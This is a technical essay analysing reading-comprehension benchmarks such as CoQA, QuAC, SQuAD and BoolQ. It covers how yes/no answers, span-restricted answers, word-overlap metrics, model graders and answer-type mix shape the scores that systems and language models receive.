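| DrQA | 7.9 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 69.8 |
| Augmented DrQA | 75.7 | 59.6 | 67.7 | 71.0 |
| DrQA with a text generator | 72.7 | 58.7 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| People | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 91.1 |

The sequence-to-sequence system generates its answers, and Reddy and colleagues note that it tends to produce common answers whether or not they occur in the passage. This hurts its score on names and dates but does little harm on yes/no questions, which need only the two most common answers, "yes" and "no". Yes/no questions contribute 0.111 × 69.6 + 0.087 × 60.2, or about 13 points, to its total score of 27.5. They make up a fifth of the questions but supply nearly half of the score.

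The four systems that can readily answer "yes" or "no" all average between 64.9 and 67.7 on these questions, although their scores on span answers range from 20.2 to 71.0. A system that can barely find a name in a passage does almost as well on yes/no questions as the best system in the table. CoQA's yes/no questions were therefore a poor way to compare the reading ability of 2018 systems, although all of the systems scored below people on them.

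### Adding two words to DrQA

To build Augmented DrQA, Reddy and colleagues appended "yes" and "no" to the end of every passage. When the human answer was "yes" or "no", they trained the system to select the matching word as its span. This raised the score from 54.7 to 67.2 on the development set, closing more than a third of the gap to the human score of 89.8.

Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no questions. The score rose by 67.8 points where the answer is "yes" and by 41.2 where it is "no":

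0.111 × 67.8 + 0.087 × 41.2 = 7.5 + 3.6 = 11.1

That is 11.1 of the 12.5 points. The sum is approximate because the shares describe the whole dataset and the scores come from the development set. Small improvements on names, numbers, dates and other answers account for most of the remainder. They may have occurred because Augmented DrQA was no longer trained to answer yes/no questions with "unknown".

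DrQA scored above zero on "yes" answers (7.9) and "no" answers (18.4) because some passages contain those words. "No" is common in ordinary prose ("no one", "no longer"), while "yes" appears mostly in dialogue, which would explain why DrQA did better on "no".

The 11.1-point improvement can be split again. If DrQA had answered "yes" to every yes/no question, it would have earned 11.1 points from them instead of 2.5, a gain of 8.6. Augmented DrQA earned 13.6, so its ability to tell "yes" from "no" added only another 2.5 points. A system that recognized yes/no questions but ignored the passage could have achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement.

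Augmented DrQA answered 69% of the yes/no questions correctly, 13 percentage points more than a constant "yes" would. The extra accuracy may have come from the passage, the earlier turns or the wording of the question, and the scores can't show which. Systems don't have to highlight supporting text as CoQA's answerers did, so a lucky "yes" scores the same as a well-founded one. The system with a text generator does select supporting text before it answers, and Reddy and colleagues count this as an advantage because a reader can check the evidence. Its overall test score was 65.1, compared with 65.4 for Augmented DrQA.

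Yes/no handling also distorts comparisons between systems. Yatskar adapted BiDAF++ to CoQA by training it to find the supporting text and to classify each question as "yes", "no" or neither. It scored 69.2 on the development set, 14.5 points above plain DrQA, and Yatskar credits part of the improvement to proper handling of yes/no questions. The comparison omits augmented DrQA, which had already gained 12.5 of those points and trailed BiDAF++ by 2.0.

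### QuAC's label beside the span

QuAC has about as many yes/no questions as CoQA but records the answers differently. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), the person answering always selects a span and labels the answer yes, no or neither. When asked whether Daffy Duck was the star of his first cartoon, the answerer chose "no" and selected a phrase that calls him barely more than an unnamed bit player. An extractive system can score on F1, the main metric, by finding that phrase. The label is predicted separately, so a system that outputs only "yes" gets no F1 credit.

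In samples of 50 passages from each dataset, Yatskar found that 21.1% of QuAC questions and 21.4% of CoQA questions had yes/no answers. Choi and colleagues counted all the QuAC questions and found 22.1% in the development set, which Yatskar sampled from, and 25.8% in the whole dataset.

QuAC's yes/no labels are much more lopsided than CoQA's answers. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of them are "yes". QuAC's questioners couldn't see the text. A likely reason for the imbalance is that when they asked about something that hadn't happened, the text usually didn't mention it, so the answerer marked the question as unanswerable. For example, "Were invasions common?", from a conversation about medieval Ireland, was marked unanswerable. CoQA's questioners could see the text, so they could deliberately write a question whose answer they knew to be "no".

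### BoolQ: yes/no questions from a search engine

BoolQ contains 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that an annotator judged sufficient to answer it. A system that always answers "yes" is right on 62.2% of the development questions and 62.3% of the test questions.

Clark and colleagues ran a test on BoolQ that would also be useful for CoQA. They trained a large BERT on the questions alone and, separately, on the passages alone. It scored 64.5% with only the question and 66.7% with only the passage, 2.3 and 4.6 points above always answering "yes". With both, it scored 78.1%. The question's wording therefore reveals very little about the answer. Clark and colleagues suggest that the passage alone helps slightly because straightforward factual paragraphs, such as Wikipedia introductions, tend to have "yes" answers.

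Their best system scored 80.4% on the test set. Annotators scored 90% on 110 questions, measured against labels that three of the researchers agreed on. The system closed about 65% of the gap between always answering "yes" and the human score. Augmented DrQA closed about 32% of the corresponding gap on CoQA's yes/no questions, though it was an older kind of system and the two human scores measure different things.

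Only 38.7% of the BoolQ questions that Clark and colleagues classified could be answered by recognizing a paraphrase. They think people use yes/no questions for more complicated matters, since someone who wants a birth year will ask for it directly. Passages also seldom state explicitly that something is false. To answer "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?", a reader has to notice that the passage describes the inland taipan as the most venomous.

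Training on SQuAD 2.0 didn't help a system answer yes/no questions. Clark and colleagues first trained a small neural system to tell SQuAD's correct answers from the plausible wrong ones, then trained it on BoolQ. It scored 69.8%, compared with 69.6% without the SQuAD step. The score rose to 75.6% when they started instead with MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. It fell to 72.9% when they removed the contradictions from MultiNLI. SQuAD 2.0 gives a system practice in rejecting wrong spans, but apparently not in recognizing that one statement rules out another. A good SQuAD score is therefore weak evidence that a system can answer yes/no questions.

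### When the passage supports neither answer

BoolQ's format assumes that each passage supports either "yes" or "no". In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) had annotators look for evidence behind 2,378 of its development questions, using a longer stretch of each article than the original passage. The annotators judged 13% unanswerable. For example, the text for a question about whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia never mentions Australia. Other questions have evidence for both answers. The answer to "Do you need to say check in chess?" depends on the game, because players customarily announce "check" in informal chess but rarely in formal competitions. For 16% of the 247 questions that five annotators all examined, different annotators marked sentences supporting opposite answers.

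The same study shows why a classifier's score on yes/no questions should be compared with the score from always giving the same answer. Rosenthal and colleagues trained a classifier on yes/no questions from TyDi QA, where 80% of the answers are "yes", and tested it on TyDi QA's English questions and on BoolQ, with the correct passage supplied. It scored 85.5 F1 on TyDi QA and 78.9 on BoolQ, while always answering "yes" scored 80.8 and 63.0. The classifier therefore improved on the constant answer by 15.9 points on BoolQ but only 4.7 on TyDi QA, even though its F1 was higher on TyDi QA.

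Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, added unanswerable questions to BoolQ, with "I don't know" as a third answer. They took half of the questions and paired each with a different passage that shared as many of the question's nouns and verbs as possible. A third of the enlarged set is unanswerable. A large BERT's accuracy on the development set fell from 72.9% to 33.6%. Sulem and colleagues conclude that systems that do well on BoolQ can't handle unanswerable questions.

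BERT's low score may instead reflect a failure of training, because it seems to have learned to give one answer to nearly every question. Its 33.6% on the enlarged set is almost exactly what it would get by always answering "I don't know", and lower than the 41% or so it would get by always answering "yes". On a second test set, where 52% of the questions are unanswerable, it scored 52.0%. The questions can't all have been hard, because the researchers judged that between 43% and 63% of the new development questions had passages unrelated to them.

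Extra training on MultiNLI raised the score to 42.7%, only about a point above the score for always answering "yes". These results don't show how hard the three-way task is for a system that has learned it properly.

### Language models that favor one answer

Current language models can also be biased toward "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, and how much this lowers their score depends on the mix of answers. On CoQA, a model that always answered "no" to yes/no questions would score 2.4 points lower overall than one that always answered "yes". On TyDi QA's yes/no questions, the first model would be right about 20% of the time and the second about 80%.

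In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on sets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and found a moderate lean towards "no". One set consists of very short reading-comprehension items, such as a statement that Julie travelled to the park followed by a question about whether she is in the bedroom. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% on this set and, by their bias measure, gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time. The highest possible score with that split is about 59%, so the model must have been right almost every time it gave the less frequent answer.

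Bhatt and Ivanova then corrected the preference without retraining the model. They measured the average log-probability it gave to each answer on 100 balanced questions, and subtracted these averages before choosing an answer to a new question. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 87.9%, so the original score had mostly reflected Llama's preference for one word. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. Corrections rarely carried over to another model, prompt or dataset, so an evaluator would have to measure the preference again for each one.

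Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" be there. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 54.8% overall, with 94% on questions whose answer is "yes" and under 10% on the rest. Hasan and colleagues report the lower of these two accuracies for each model, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and about 50% for random guessing. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%. The team turned off step-by-step reasoning where it could, so the models might do better in normal use.

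Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concludes that models favor the word "no" in English, whatever it means in context. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then in yes/no form. When "no" meant rejecting the first option, all five answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option. But the results for "Do you disagree?" questions, where "no" meant accepting the first option, don't fit Braun's conclusion. All five answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had chosen it 2,915 times out of 3,394 but answered "no" only 1,390 times. In both wordings, the models accepted the first option less often than in the original choice, perhaps because being listed first had made it more attractive there.

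*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these possibilities by independently varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas and found some bias in all 23 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mainly favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word but tended to approve of whatever the question proposed, even when the options were "A" and "B". Huang models the bias as changing an answer most easily when the two sides are nearly balanced. It should therefore matter less on a CoQA question that the passage plainly answers than on one that requires an inference.

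Researchers can change either the data or the metric to keep a model's preference for one answer from inflating its score. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) starts with a set of contract clauses in which about 97% of the answers are "no", and balances the two classes before testing. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) keeps its uneven data and averages the accuracies on the two classes, as in the fourth column of the CoQA table above. When judging whether reasoning steps were correct, Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.9% by ordinary accuracy and 69.1% by this average.

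## Span answers and free-form answers: how free CoQA's answers are

Most CoQA answers are spans of the passage, as all SQuAD answers are, although Stanford NLP's page for CoQA lists free-form answers among the dataset's unique features. Reddy and colleagues found 66.8% of CoQA's answers word for word in the passage when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, and 37% when they didn't.

The difference of about 30 points comes from trivial edits. In a conversation about New Jersey, for example, an answerer wrote "Delaware River and Pennsylvania." with a full stop where the passage has a semicolon, so the answer is a span only under the loose rule. The loose rule is the better guide to scores because CoQA's scoring program ignores the same differences. The program also ignores articles, so it counts "an ax" as a span of "the heavy ax", and by its standard the share of spans is slightly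 above 66.8%.

### The answers that are not spans

Reddy and colleagues took 100 conversations and sorted the answers that don't occur in the passage:

| Answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | | 48.5% |
| "No" | | 30.3% |
| Passage text edited to read naturally | "vandals", from "vandalism in the neighborhoods" | 14.3% |
| A count | "Two", where the passage names English and Spanish | 5.1% |
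| A choice offered in the question | "Older", to a question whether Jenny is older or younger | 1.8% |

These shares don't match the dataset as a whole. "Yes" and "no" make up 78.8% of this sample but 19.8% of all CoQA answers. Since 33.2% of all answers aren't spans, "yes" and "no" can make up at most 60% of the non-span answers.

The mismatch comes from how Reddy and colleagues chose the sample. Each question in the development and test sets has four human answers, and they sampled only questions for which none of the four was a span of the passage. If one person wrote "It is free" and another wrote the span "free", they excluded the question. They seldom excluded yes/no questions, because people tend to give the same one-word answer and that word is often missing from the passage. "No" occurs in passages more often than "yes", which may be why "no" is rarer in the sample than its share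 of the whole dataset would suggest.

About 12% of CoQA's answers, or roughly one in eight, are free-form in the sense that a person wrote something other than a stock reply or a copy of the passage. This is the share left after subtracting "yes", "no" and "unknown" from the 33.2%. Multiplying the sample's shares by 33.2% would wrongly put counts, choices and edited text at 7% of all answers.

Even these answers usually stay close to the text. The table breaks down the edits made for natural wording. The last column shows the highest F1 that any span of the quoted words would score against the edited answer.

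| Edit | Passage | Answer | Share of edits | Best span's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several changes | "She would give her baby sister one of her toy horses" | "She gave her a toy horse." | 41.4% | 57 |
| Added pronoun | "is free" | "It is free" | 16.0% | 80 |
| Changed word form | "vandalism in the neighborhoods" | "vandals" | 13.9% | 0 |
| Added article | "the heavy ax" | "an ax" | 7.2% | 100 |
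| Another word added or removed | "It had somewhat changed" | "It had changed" | 21.0% | 86 |

Reddy and colleagues write that more than two-thirds of these edits change a single word, but the shares they list add up to only about 58%. Either way, most of the edits lower an extractive system's score only slightly. The exceptions are short answers whose only important word has changed form, such as "vandals".

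### The best possible score with spans

Yatskar calculated the highest score an extractive system could get on CoQA if it could also answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The system scored 100 whenever the human answer was one of those three words. For every other answer, Yatskar used CoQA's scoring program to find the passage span with the highest F1. The average was 97.8.

No real system could reach 97.8 this way, because picking the best span requires knowing the answer. But a system loses at most 2.2 points by being restricted to spans. People score 89.8 on the development set, so an extractive system could in principle beat them by eight points. Without the fixed replies "yes" and "no", however, the maximum would fall by almost 20 points, to about 78.

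Yatskar found that 9.3% of the answers in 50 passages were neither yes/no answers nor plain spans. Answerers had added a pronoun or similar reference in 3.2% of all answers and made other changes for fluency in 4.2%. Another 1.3% were counts, and 0.6% were choices from the question. If these answers account for the whole loss of 2.2 points, the best span still scores about 76 on them on average.

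Results from 2018 fit this calculation. Yatskar's extractive system, BiDAF++ with a yes/no classifier, scored 67.8 on the test set. Reddy and colleagues' combined system, which finds a span and then rewrites it, scored 65.1. The gap can't be attributed to the two approaches alone, because BiDAF++ also used word representations from a language model trained on a large amount of text and marked the previous answers in the passage.

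It is fairer to compare the combined system with Augmented DrQA, since both use DrQA to find the span. The combined system then passes the span and the question to a text generator, which writes the final answer. Augmented DrQA has no generator but scored slightly higher, at 65.4, so the generator didn't improve the overall score. One reason may be that the generator was trained on correct spans, but in the test its input included DrQA's mistakes.

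### Why answerers stayed close to the passage

CoQA's interface gave answerers a copied span to edit, so the easiest way to answer was to change as little as possible. By contrast, annotators for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, were encouraged to use their own words, and the interface didn't allow copying.

Reddy and colleagues defend their design as a compromise between natural answers and reliable scoring, since freely written answers vary too much for a program to score well. The human F1 of 88.8 supports their argument, because people's answers couldn't overlap this much if everyone had chosen different words.

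The comparison with QuAC suggests that keeping answers short matters at least as much for human agreement as copying them from the passage. All of QuAC's answers are spans, but they average 15.1 words, compared with 2.7 in CoQA, and human F1 on QuAC is only 74.6. Two people who select long spans often disagree about where to start and stop. QuAC's questions are also more open-ended, so length is probably not the only cause of the low score.

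The compromise works less well on the answers that people did change. These are F1 scores on the questions from the 100 conversations:

| Answer | Augmented DrQA | DrQA with a text generator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage text edited to read naturally | 37.6 | 32.3 | 77.2 |
| A count | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.3 |
| A choice offered in the question | 0.0 | 46.4 | 94.3 |

People score 91.1 on development questions with a span answer but 77.2 on those with edited text. Correct answers can use different words, so some of that gap must come from wording rather than errors. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that finding a perfect measure for such answers is an open problem.

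Augmented DrQA almost completely fails at counting and choosing, because an extractive system can't produce an answer that isn't in the passage. The text generator helps with these questions. Given the span "current affairs, politics, and culture", it correctly answered "three". When the question was whether something helps or hurts people's memory, it was given a span about an obsession that may prevent brains from remembering, and it answered "hurt".

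These abilities add very little to the overall CoQA score. By Yatskar's shares, the generator's advantage adds about 0.2 points for counting (1.3% of 16.0) and 0.3 for choosing (0.6% of 46.4). Even perfect counting would raise Augmented DrQA's total by only about 1.2 points. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have little reason to build a system that can count, and small losses on other questions could easily hide the improvement.

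### Correct answers in whole sentences

Language models can write any answer, and unless the prompt asks for a short one, they often reply in a sentence. Word overlap then penalizes them for being correct at length. Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of ready-made tests for language models, uses a SQuAD question about a passage on the 2016 American football final as an example: "If Roman numerals were used, what would Super Bowl 50 have been called?" The reference answers are "Super Bowl L" and "L". Four possible replies would get these scores:

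| Reply | Correct | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Bowl L" | yes | 100 | 100 |
| "It would have been called Super Bowl L." | yes | 0 | 55 |
| "If Roman numerals had been used, Super Bowl 50 would have been called Super Bowl L." | yes | 0 | 32 |
| "Super Bowl 50" | no | 0 | 67 |

The second reply has eight words, including all three in the reference, so precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 55. The wrong answer shares two of its three words with the reference and scores higher than both correct sentences.

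If a reply of *n* words contains the whole of a reference answer of *r* words, precision is *r*/*n* and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2*r* / (*n* + *r*).

A ten-word sentence that contains a correct answer of average length scores an F1 of about 48 on SQuAD, where answers average 3.2 words, and 43 on CoQA. If the reference is "yes", a ten-word reply that contains the word scores only 18. Extra words therefore lower the score most when the reference is a single word, as with all of CoQA's "yes" and "no" answers.

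Some CoQA results in *Olmo 3* are hard to explain except by the form of the answers. When base models write their own answers, Gemma 2 27B scores 14.9 and the smaller Gemma 2 9B scores 71.5. When they pick from a list, the larger model is slightly ahead, 94.3 to 92.7, so it is very unlikely to be that much worse at reading. A base model isn't trained to hold a conversation and may keep writing after it has answered, which would lower its F1 just as answering in a long sentence would.

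### Word overlap against model graders

Many researchers now use a model grader instead, a language model that compares an answer with the reference and labels it correct or incorrect. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested how well model grades and word-overlap scores match human judgments. They used four reading-comprehension datasets with mostly extractive answers (Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA), but not SQuAD or CoQA. Eight open-weight models answered the questions after reasoning step by step, and two of the researchers judged 1,288 of the answers.

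| Method | Average correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| F1, counted as correct above 50 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as grader | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as grader | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as grader | 0.85 |

Ho and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for F1. The best, 30, raised F1's correlation only to 0.45. In one of their examples, the reference is "2" and the model answers "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made". F1 is 0 because the scoring program doesn't treat "2" and "two" as the same number. Both the human judge and the Qwen grader accepted the answer.

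If word overlap lowered every model's score by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly. On HotpotQA, it doesn't:

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |

Mixtral is 31 points behind on F1 but 2 points ahead according to the grader. The two models' ranking also reverses on DROP. Presumably Mixtral puts its answers in longer sentences, so a comparison by F1 mostly measures how briefly each model answers.

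The correlation of 0.85 is probably somewhat optimistic. Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of their initial 200 questions because the reference answer was wrong. In ordinary use, a grader would also have to judge answers to such questions, and would often follow the wrong reference. Each answer also had only one human judge, although the two judges could discuss unclear cases.

The grader's accuracy depends on the answer type. The Qwen grader's correlation with human judgments was 0.90 on numbers and 0.86 on names, but 0.35 on occupations. One question was which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model answered with a list of five occupations that included acting. The human judge rejected this answer, but the grader accepted it. F1 would have correctly penalized the extra words in this case.

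The Qwen grader's correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91 when it was not given the passage, perhaps because comparing two short answers rarely requires the passage. Ho and colleagues also found that it makes little difference whether the grader checks every answer or only those that fail exact match, so accepting exact matches automatically saves computation.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports an even larger gap for ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L's agreement with people was 0.14, compared with 0.72 when GPT-4o mini graded the answers. But the test used only 200 answers, and the researchers deliberately included many on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed. On a random sample, both would probably agree with people more often, and the gap would probably be smaller.

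The same study uses SQuAD without the passages, so it tests recall rather than reading comprehension. It also counts a refusal to answer as an error, which would be wrong for SQuAD 2.0 with its passages, where abstaining is often correct. Grading SQuAD 2.0 requires knowing which questions are unanswerable.

Word overlap can still work for comparing whole systems. *CUS-QA* (2025), a study of questions about local knowledge, found that most automatic measures ranked systems much as people did on text questions. Many of the answers were names, which leave little room for different wording. For individual answers, model graders' judgments matched people's more closely. The ranking result doesn't necessarily contradict the reversal on HotpotQA, since word overlap can rank systems fairly if their answers are about the same length.

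The two methods can also be combined. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge with lists as answers, uses a model grader to decide whether each list item is correct, then calculates precision, recall and F1 over items instead of words. In a check of 571 answers from three models, these scores correlated at 0.965 with scores based on human decisions. The method would suit CoQA's answer "Annie, Melanie and Josh", because a reply naming only two of the visitors would get partial credit regardless of its wording.

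The score also depends on which model grades the answers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders, and 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 passed a stricter test of whether they agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Readers of a report therefore need to know which language model graded the answers.

### How current test suites run SQuAD and CoQA

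Inspect Evals uses SQuAD 2.0 and keeps the unanswerable questions. The model gets a paragraph and a question, with instructions to use no outside information and to return "unanswerable" if the paragraph has no answer. Inspect Evals compares the reply with the reference by exact match and F1. For an unanswerable question, the reference is the word "unanswerable" instead of the empty answer in the original data.

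This small change affects the scores. SQuAD's own rule gives no partial credit on these questions. But with "unanswerable" as the reference, the reply "The question is unanswerable" has one correct word out of three after the article is removed, so its F1 is 50. "The passage doesn't say" would earn 0, although it also correctly abstains.

Hugging Face's scoring program for SQuAD 2.0 reports exact match and F1 for all questions together, and separately for answerable and unanswerable ones. The separate scores show whether a model lost points by abstaining too often or by answering when it shouldn't. If the model outputs a probability that each question is unanswerable, an evaluator can also set the threshold above which the program counts a question as unanswerable.

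Olmo 3's developers use the 2016 version of SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions. Their SQuAD scores therefore don't measure abstention, and comparing them with the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard would be misleading. CoQA has so few unanswerable questions that their treatment hardly matters.

The prompts in the Olmo suite for small models also differ, with five solved examples for SQuAD and none for CoQA. Examples show a model how short its answer should be. *The Illusion of Progress* found that five examples brought ROUGE-based results closer to those from a model grader, partly because the models' answers then looked more like the references. If the suite for larger models uses the same prompts, the difference in examples could help explain why Gemma 2 27B scores 93.0 on SQuAD but 14.9 on CoQA when it writes its answers.

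Developers can avoid the problem of wording by not having the model write an answer. Olmo 3 uses multiple-choice versions of five short-answer datasets, including SQuAD and CoQA, because a correct reply can be missing from the list of reference answers. For small models, it instead measures the probability the model assigns to the human answer. It divides the answer's negative log-probability by its length in bytes to get bits per byte, where lower is better. If a model gives the answer "three" a probability of 1/32, that is 5 bits for 5 bytes, or 1 bit per byte.

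*Byte Language Models* uses another variant, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and selects the candidate with the highest total. The model can't lose points for a long sentence, but this method tends to favor short candidates because every extra token lowers the total. The test also no longer shows whether the model could have produced the answer without seeing it among the candidates.

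CoQA's yes/no questions may also make scores noisier in these suites. Olmo 3's developers removed BoolQ because models tended to switch between favoring the more common answer and favoring the less common one, which made the scores too noisy for comparing models. They kept CoQA, where "yes" and "no" make up a fifth of the answers, so similar switching could move a model's score by a few points even if the model reads no better or worse.

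## Comparing scores across datasets: reweighting by answer type and transferring models

DrQA scored 54.7 F1 on CoQA's development set. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the system, reported 78.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1's development set. This 24-point difference doesn't prove that CoQA is the harder test of reading, because a fifth of CoQA's questions are answered "yes" or "no", and plain DrQA can hardly ever give either answer.

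Reweighting separates the effect of the mix of answer types from everything else. It averages a system's scores on each answer type in one dataset, weighting each score by that type's share of the other dataset. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

The shares come from Reddy and colleagues:

| Answer type | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
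| Named entity | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| Noun phrase | 19.6% | 25.0% |
| Yes | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| No | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Number | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Date or time | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Other | 18.1% | 15.5% |

The SQuAD column adds up to about 100%, although many SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer. It therefore seems to cover only the answerable questions, which would leave abstention out of the comparison.

Without "yes" and "no" answers, CoQA has similar shares of named entities and noun phrases to SQuAD. Named entities make up 35.8% of CoQA's remaining answers and 35.9% of SQuAD's answers, while noun phrases make up 24.5% and 25.0%. SQuAD has a larger share of numbers and dates (23.6% against 17.1%), and CoQA has a larger share of other answer types.

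### Reweighting the CoQA scores

If *w* is the share of a type and *F* is the system's F1 on it, the overall score is the sum of *w* × *F* over the seven types. For DrQA with CoQA's shares, in the order of the table, that is

0.287 × 72.6 + 0.196 × 64.9 + 0.111 × 7.9 + 0.087 × 18.4 + 0.098 × 66.3 + 0.039 × 79.0 + 0.181 × 53.5 = 55.3

This is close to DrQA's actual score of 54.7. It isn't identical, partly because the shares describe the whole dataset and the scores come from the development set. With SQuAD's shares and the same seven scores, the sum is

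0.359 × 72.6 + 0.250 × 64.9 + 0.000 × 7.9 + 0.001 × 18.4 + 0.165 × 66.3 + 0.071 × 79.0 + 0.155 × 53.5 = 67.1

The same calculation for the other systems gives:

| System | Actual CoQA score | With CoQA's mix | With SQuAD's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 27.5 | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with copying | 45.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 |
| DrQA | 54.7 | 55.3 | 67.1 |
| DrQA with a text generator | 66.2 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
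| Augmented DrQA | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| People | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.4 |

Augmented DrQA leads plain DrQA by 12 points when scores are weighted by CoQA's mix of answer types, and by less than 2 when they are weighted by SQuAD's. Most of the change comes from dropping "yes" and "no" answers. DrQA averages 65.9 on CoQA's remaining answers, weighted by their original proportions, so SQuAD's larger share of numbers and dates adds about one more point.

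Other gaps grow under SQuAD's mix of answer types. DrQA's lead over the sequence-to-sequence system with copying rises from 10 points with CoQA's mix to more than 25 with SQuAD's. The size of the gap between two systems therefore depends partly on the types of answers in the test.

Reweighting hardly changes the human score because people do about equally well on most answer types. It has a large effect only when the proportions of answer types differ between datasets and the system's scores also differ between types.

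The systems rank in the same order with both mixes, but a different mix could change the order. DrQA with a text generator scores 71.7 on numbers, compared with 69.0 for Augmented DrQA. If numbers made up more than about a third of the answers and the other types kept their relative proportions, the system with the generator would score higher overall.

### DrQA's actual score on SQuAD

Reweighting assumes that each type of answer is equally hard in both datasets. This assumption is wrong for DrQA, which scored 78.8 on SQuAD's development set and 79.0 on its test set, well above the 67.1 that reweighting gives. The mix of answer types explains about half of the 24-point difference between DrQA's scores on the two datasets. The other half arises because names, numbers and other answers of the same type are easier for DrQA to find in SQuAD.

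Reddy and colleagues trained plain DrQA with "unknown" as the target for many yes/no questions, but that can't be the main reason for the gap. Augmented DrQA didn't have that problem, and its reweighted score is still 10 points below 78.8.

Subject matter probably explains part of the difference in scores. SQuAD's passages all come from Wikipedia, and Augmented DrQA scored 72.0 on CoQA's Wikipedia passages, about 5 points above its overall CoQA score.

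Another likely reason is that SQuAD's questions contain more words that DrQA can match to the passage. DrQA's input marks each passage word that also appears in the question, and includes a softer measure that can connect related words such as "car" and "vehicle". When Chen and colleagues removed both features, the SQuAD score fell from 78.8 to 59.4. CoQA's questions are short, and many use a pronoun in place of a name, so they offer fewer matches. CoQA's longer passages also contain more wrong spans.

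Some of the difference may come from the systems. The two versions of DrQA used different word representations, and the CoQA version had 300 hidden units per layer, compared with 128 in the SQuAD version. The scoring rules matter less, since on both datasets the system's answer is effectively compared with the closest match among about three human answers.

The reweighted 67.1 is best understood as an estimated score on a version of CoQA with SQuAD's mix of answers. It helps explain why two systems' scores are far apart on CoQA, but it poorly predicts what either would score on SQuAD.

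### The same procedure with different texts

The gap between DrQA's two scores has too many possible causes to isolate one. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran a much better controlled test with their four new SQuAD test sets. They reused the original interface, instructions and time limits, adjusted the pay for inflation, and matched the passages to SQuAD's in length, so the main change was the source of the text. They then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard on the new sets without retraining.

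The team tried the same reweighting by answer type. The mix of answer types differed slightly from SQuAD's, with more names of people in the *New York Times* set and more adjective phrases in the Amazon set. For each system, they calculated F1 for each answer type on SQuAD, then averaged those scores, weighting each type by its share of the new set. The difference in mix explained only a small fraction of the drops in score.

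They also tried two finer classifications. The first, how much the grammar of the question differs from that of the sentence with the answer, also explained only a small fraction of the drops. The second was the kind of reasoning required, which they labelled by hand for 192 questions per set. Matching the wording required world knowledge in 20.3% of the Reddit questions and 18.8% of the Amazon ones, but in only 8.3% of SQuAD's. Even so, reweighting by reasoning type explained virtually none of the drops.

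The drops are large, with one version of BiDAF scoring 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on the Amazon reviews. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their average score fell only from 95.1 to 92.1. The reviews are therefore not much harder for people, but they are harder for the systems for some reason that none of the three classifications captures.

Comparisons between systems carried over to the new test sets much better than the scores themselves. On each new set, a system's score is close to a linear function of its SQuAD score. The slope for Amazon reviews is 1.36, so a 1-point lead on SQuAD usually became a slightly larger lead there. There were exceptions, such as XLNet, the best system on SQuAD, which lost nearly 10 F1 points on *New York Times* passages, far more than systems with similar SQuAD scores.

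### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A transfer experiment is a more direct way to compare two datasets. Researchers train a system on one and test it on the other, and if both require the same abilities, the system should lose little. Yatskar did this with BiDAF++ on CoQA, QuAC and SQuAD 2.0. These are F1 scores on the development sets:

| Training data | Tested on QuAC | Tested on CoQA | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 |
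|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 60.6 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| QuAC only | | 29.1 | 25.4 |
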